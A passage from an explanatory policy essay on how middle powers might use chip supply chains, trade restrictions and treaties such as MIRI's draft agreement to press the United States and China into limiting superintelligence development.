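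Some civilian uses of AI are more like landmines, because each use adds to the total harm and member states can reduce that harm at home. If a country forbids companies to let AI pose as a human, fewer of its residents will be deceived, even if its neighbours do nothing.

A single holdout could defeat a ban on superintelligence, so the ban would need enforcement. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* describes the United States, China, Russia and other powers jointly threatening any country that tries to build superintelligence, and cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. In that strike, a great power attacked a much weaker state. Canada and Norway could not credibly threaten the United States or China, so the plan depends on governments that a coalition of willing states would leave out.

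A treaty banning superintelligence among willing states might instead serve as a text for the great powers to join later. Javadi, writing about AI treaties in general, prefers a binding treaty with few members, which they could then work to extend, to a weaker one with many. The TPNW's negotiators wrote rules for admitting nuclear-armed states in the hope that those states would eventually join. If an alarming incident changed minds in Washington or Beijing, governments could move faster with definitions and inspection rules already agreed. This would help only if the incident was frightening enough to change policy but mild enough to leave time to act.

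## Middle-power coalitions that use trade and chip supply

Some researchers want middle powers to press the United States and China into accepting limits on superintelligence by withholding goods and closing markets. This differs sharply from humanitarian disarmament, where members of the mine ban treaty criticised American policy but never stopped trading with the United States over it. A trade restriction hurts the countries that impose it as well as its target, and hurts them far more than stigmatising a weapon does. A coalition that relied on trade would therefore need large economies that kept accepting their own losses.

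### An agreement that starts at a fifth of the world

The fullest proposal of this kind builds on *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, which describes a strategy it calls the "Vassal's Wager". A middle power allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a major war along the way. Even then, the middle power could do nothing if the superpower later ignored its sovereignty. The proposal concludes that most middle powers would do better to stop everyone, including their allies, from building superintelligence.

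Their agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Until then, governments could show one another that they were willing without paying much or provoking a superpower. After that, it would work as follows:

1. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
2. They press every country to join a system of inspections and limits on AI development.
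3. If anyone outside that system crosses an agreed red line, all members impose the matching penalty together. Penalties rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases, members treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

If the coalition sets penalties in advance, outsiders know what to expect, and if members impose them together, any retaliation is spread across the coalition. The drafters expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows. One superpower might eventually join to isolate its rival.

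The population requirement is harder to meet than the economic one. The European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Canada produce more than a quarter of world output but have only about 9% of the world's people. Adding India would take their share of the population past 20%. Without India, they would fall slightly short of 20% even if Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Mexico joined.

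Neither threshold measures control over chips. A coalition could pass both without Taiwan or South Korea, and would then have much less to withhold.

### What the ozone treaty did to non-members

The main precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty barred members from importing these chemicals from non-members starting in 1990, and from exporting them to non-members starting in 1993. Members also stopped importing certain products containing the chemicals, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it was obeying the treaty's limits.

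Staying out therefore brought little advantage. A factory in a non-member state could keep using CFCs, but it would lose foreign customers and eventually its foreign suppliers. The treaty also made joining easier by giving developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members agreed to create a fund to help them switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

About two dozen governments signed the protocol on its first day, and every UN member had joined by 2009. Members have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level around 2040. The trade restrictions probably helped, but their effect is hard to measure separately because the money, the evidence of damage and the substitutes all arrived in the same few years.

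The comparison with the Montreal Protocol is weaker for a middle-power AI agreement, because the United States was a leading producer of CFCs and pushed for the treaty. The protocol could take effect only after countries accounting for two thirds of world consumption had joined. Its trade restrictions then worked on smaller economies that needed the members' goods and markets. A middle-power coalition would be trying to use such restrictions against the two largest AI producers. Refrigerator makers could also replace CFCs with other chemicals, but a developer of superintelligence has no substitute that offers the same power.

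### A draft led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China rather than by middle powers. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American organisation where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

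Their draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Some models still near the state of the art in August 2025 had exceeded that limit. Training DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about three times as many operations. Runs above 10^22 operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

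| | Middle-power agreement | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Any states with 20% of world GDP and population | The United States and China |
| Control | Members apply agreed penalties together | A council on which each founder has a veto |
| Main targets of pressure | The superpowers | Smaller countries that stay out |
| Main political obstacle | Superpowers can press members one at a time | Neither founder has agreed to stop |

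The two plans can be combined. The middle-power proposal suggests using MIRI's limits and inspections as the system that coalition members would press others to join.

MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country joining if its members control chip production. Outsiders could not buy enough new chips for a large training run, and the chips they already had would wear out or become obsolete. Members would refuse AI services from outside the coalition and get supervised access to its computers. A country that left would have to help disable its large chip clusters over 12 months.

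*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also favours export controls, partly to stop countries from becoming "compute havens" where developers could escape regulation.

In MIRI's argument, the countries outside the agreement are mostly small. It assumes that China, the United States and their close allies are members, which would make it almost impossible for anyone else to produce the most advanced chips. This is a good answer to the fear that a minor state might break the agreement, but it doesn't show that the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could stop the United States.

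### Who controls each link

Production of advanced AI chips depends on a few companies, several of them in middle powers or Taiwan. The columns below about the United States matter as much as the locations, because a supplier may need American parts or protection.

| Link | Main companies | Location | American control | American protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States | Direct | Not needed |
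| Lithography, which prints circuits on silicon | ASML, with mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf | Netherlands and Germany | Essential parts, software and a government licence | NATO |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | American designs, tools and software | Support against China, without a formal defence treaty |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea and the United States | Micron is American; the Korean firms use American technology | Defence treaty with South Korea |

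Dylan concludes in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, based on interviews with former American and Dutch officials, that ASML gave the Netherlands little influence over Washington. Yet lithography looks like the strongest position for a middle power, because ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines used for the most advanced chips.

The interviews concerned American pressure on the Dutch between 2022 and 2024 to stop selling China some of ASML's older machines. Washington could have used its foreign direct product rule, which lets it control foreign goods made with American technology. Former officials said it held back mainly out of respect for alliances, and none cited fear of Dutch retaliation.

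The rule lets Washington block a sale, but it cannot by itself make ASML sell a machine to an American factory. If the Dutch refused, Washington would have to use other pressure, such as cutting off the light sources that ASML's subsidiary makes in California, without which ASML could not build EUV machines. The refusal would also hurt other middle powers, because TSMC and the Korean chipmakers are among ASML's main customers.

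Dylan sets three conditions for real leverage. The leading power must be unable to replace the good, a cutoff must hurt that power more than the supplier, and the supplier must withstand retaliation. A coalition could meet these conditions better than the Netherlands alone, especially if Germany and South Korea joined. The Dutch never threatened to cut off the United States, so the case is not evidence of how Washington would respond to a serious threat.

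Halting chip or memory deliveries would slow new data centres within months. Refusing to sell new lithography machines would take longer to have an effect, since chipmakers could keep using the ones they had. ASML could speed this up by withdrawing the engineers who help maintain those machines.

Taiwan could cause the quickest and largest disruption, but it has the least freedom to do so. Cutting off American customers would endanger the US support it relies on against China. It would also struggle to sign a treaty, because most governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that their draft treaty copy Taiwan's nuclear arrangements, under which it accepts international inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

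### Retaliation before the coalition is strong

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) predicts that the United States would react even to middle powers cooperating to build their own AI capacity. The US could restrict chips and cloud services, impose tariffs on semiconductors, or use security ties to discourage members. A coalition trying to stop American AI development would probably face much stronger pressure.

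The US government recently showed how quickly it can cut off access to AI models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The episode exposed other countries' dependence on American models, although American customers lost access too.

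Many of the likely members already belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 signatories that aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), from the Japanese think tank JIIA, suggests that partners use the group's dependence on them to win common standards for military AI from within. This would provoke less retaliation than an embargo, but members could win only the standards that Washington accepted. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would rule out membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's, but could not establish whether officials would send it.

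The superpowers could also offer individual members deals to leave the coalition. One of the middle-power proposal's drafters conceded in an online discussion that its first version did not address this, and suggested very heavy penalties for defectors. The drafter thought members would stay only if their leaders were convinced of the danger. A leader who expected superintelligence to destroy the country's independence even in the best case would be hard to tempt with a trade deal.

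That reply is plausible for committed leaders, but the agreement has to last after they leave office. A newly elected government might doubt the danger and see only the cost of the sanctions. Penalties for leaving would help, though they might also discourage countries from joining.

### Existing chips and Chinese substitutes

Stopping exports would not affect the chips already in American and Chinese data centres, and developers could use those chips more efficiently. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls each year to about a third of the previous year's amount. If that continued, the same number of chips would be about nine times as useful for training after two years. Breakdowns would reduce the number of chips, but probably not fast enough to cancel this gain.

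MIRI's draft restricts research as well as chips and requires governments to find existing clusters. A middle-power coalition could restrict research at home, but its inspectors could not enter data centres in Texas or Inner Mongolia without US or Chinese permission. An embargo would therefore slow the growth of AI computing without stopping work on the machines already installed there.

A supply cut also gives customers a reason to develop substitutes. After Japan tightened controls on chip-making chemicals in 2019, South Korea invested in making more of them itself. China, which has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, is trying to build every link of the chip supply chain itself, though MIRI says progress is slow because the technology is so complex. Even so, the United States would lose more than China from an embargo on both, because it still gets its best chips from Taiwan. Washington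 could reasonably say that the coalition was helping China catch up.

Restricting imports of AI services would affect both superpowers' companies and could work sooner than a lithography ban. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht argues that lost foreign revenue could make investors less ambitious, though the great powers' home markets might still sustain progress. He calls Dutch export controls an "appealing desperation move" for countries that have missed out on AI. Import restrictions would work poorly against Chinese models with public parameters, since users can download them without buying a service.

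### A claim of self-defence against nuclear powers

If sanctions failed, the middle-power proposal would let members claim self-defence against the most dangerous AI projects. The UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

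MIRI's draft also allows force, which *Article XII* describes as a last resort, normally after trade sanctions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. But under the middle-power plan, the main targets would be two countries much stronger than the coalition's members.

The drafters answer that a world without an agreement is also likely to end in war. In their model, a superpower that sees itself losing the race has a strong reason to attack the leader's AI programme before it is too late. They hope economic pressure would give middle powers time to build up military deterrence. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* similarly proposes that European states announce thresholds in advance, but recommends leaving them partly ambiguous.

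The danger of war between superpowers is a reason to seek an agreement, but it does not make a threat from middle powers credible. If nobody believed the threat, it could cause the war it was meant to prevent. France and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons, but they would have to convince Washington or Beijing that they would risk their own destruction over a data centre.

### Why members might prefer access

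Middle powers could use the same leverage to get advanced AI. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligence, recommends that they supply the United States with chips in return for guaranteed access to its best models. If the United States refused, Forethought argues, they should be prepared to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. It also suggests enforcing the deal with "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access.

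A demand for access is easier to grant than a demand for a ban, because American companies want foreign customers. The United Arab Emirates has used its money and energy resources to obtain advanced models and large data centre investments, according to Chatham House. Similar deals could divide a coalition. If South Korea secured good terms for itself, the remaining members would have less to bargain with and more reason to seek their own deals.

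The drafters answer that guaranteed access is worthless if the system escapes control, and that a country that used superintelligence to dominate the world would no longer need to honour its promises. To address the second problem, Forethought wants superintelligence built to refuse to help crush other countries. It also says that middle powers should demand a pause if American dominance looks likely, but expects that the United States may refuse, since it would give up a great deal by pausing if the risk of losing control is low.

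A government that thinks loss of control is likely has good reason to use its chip supply to seek a ban, but one that mainly fears being left behind will trade chips for access to advanced AI, and those chips will help the leading developers go faster.
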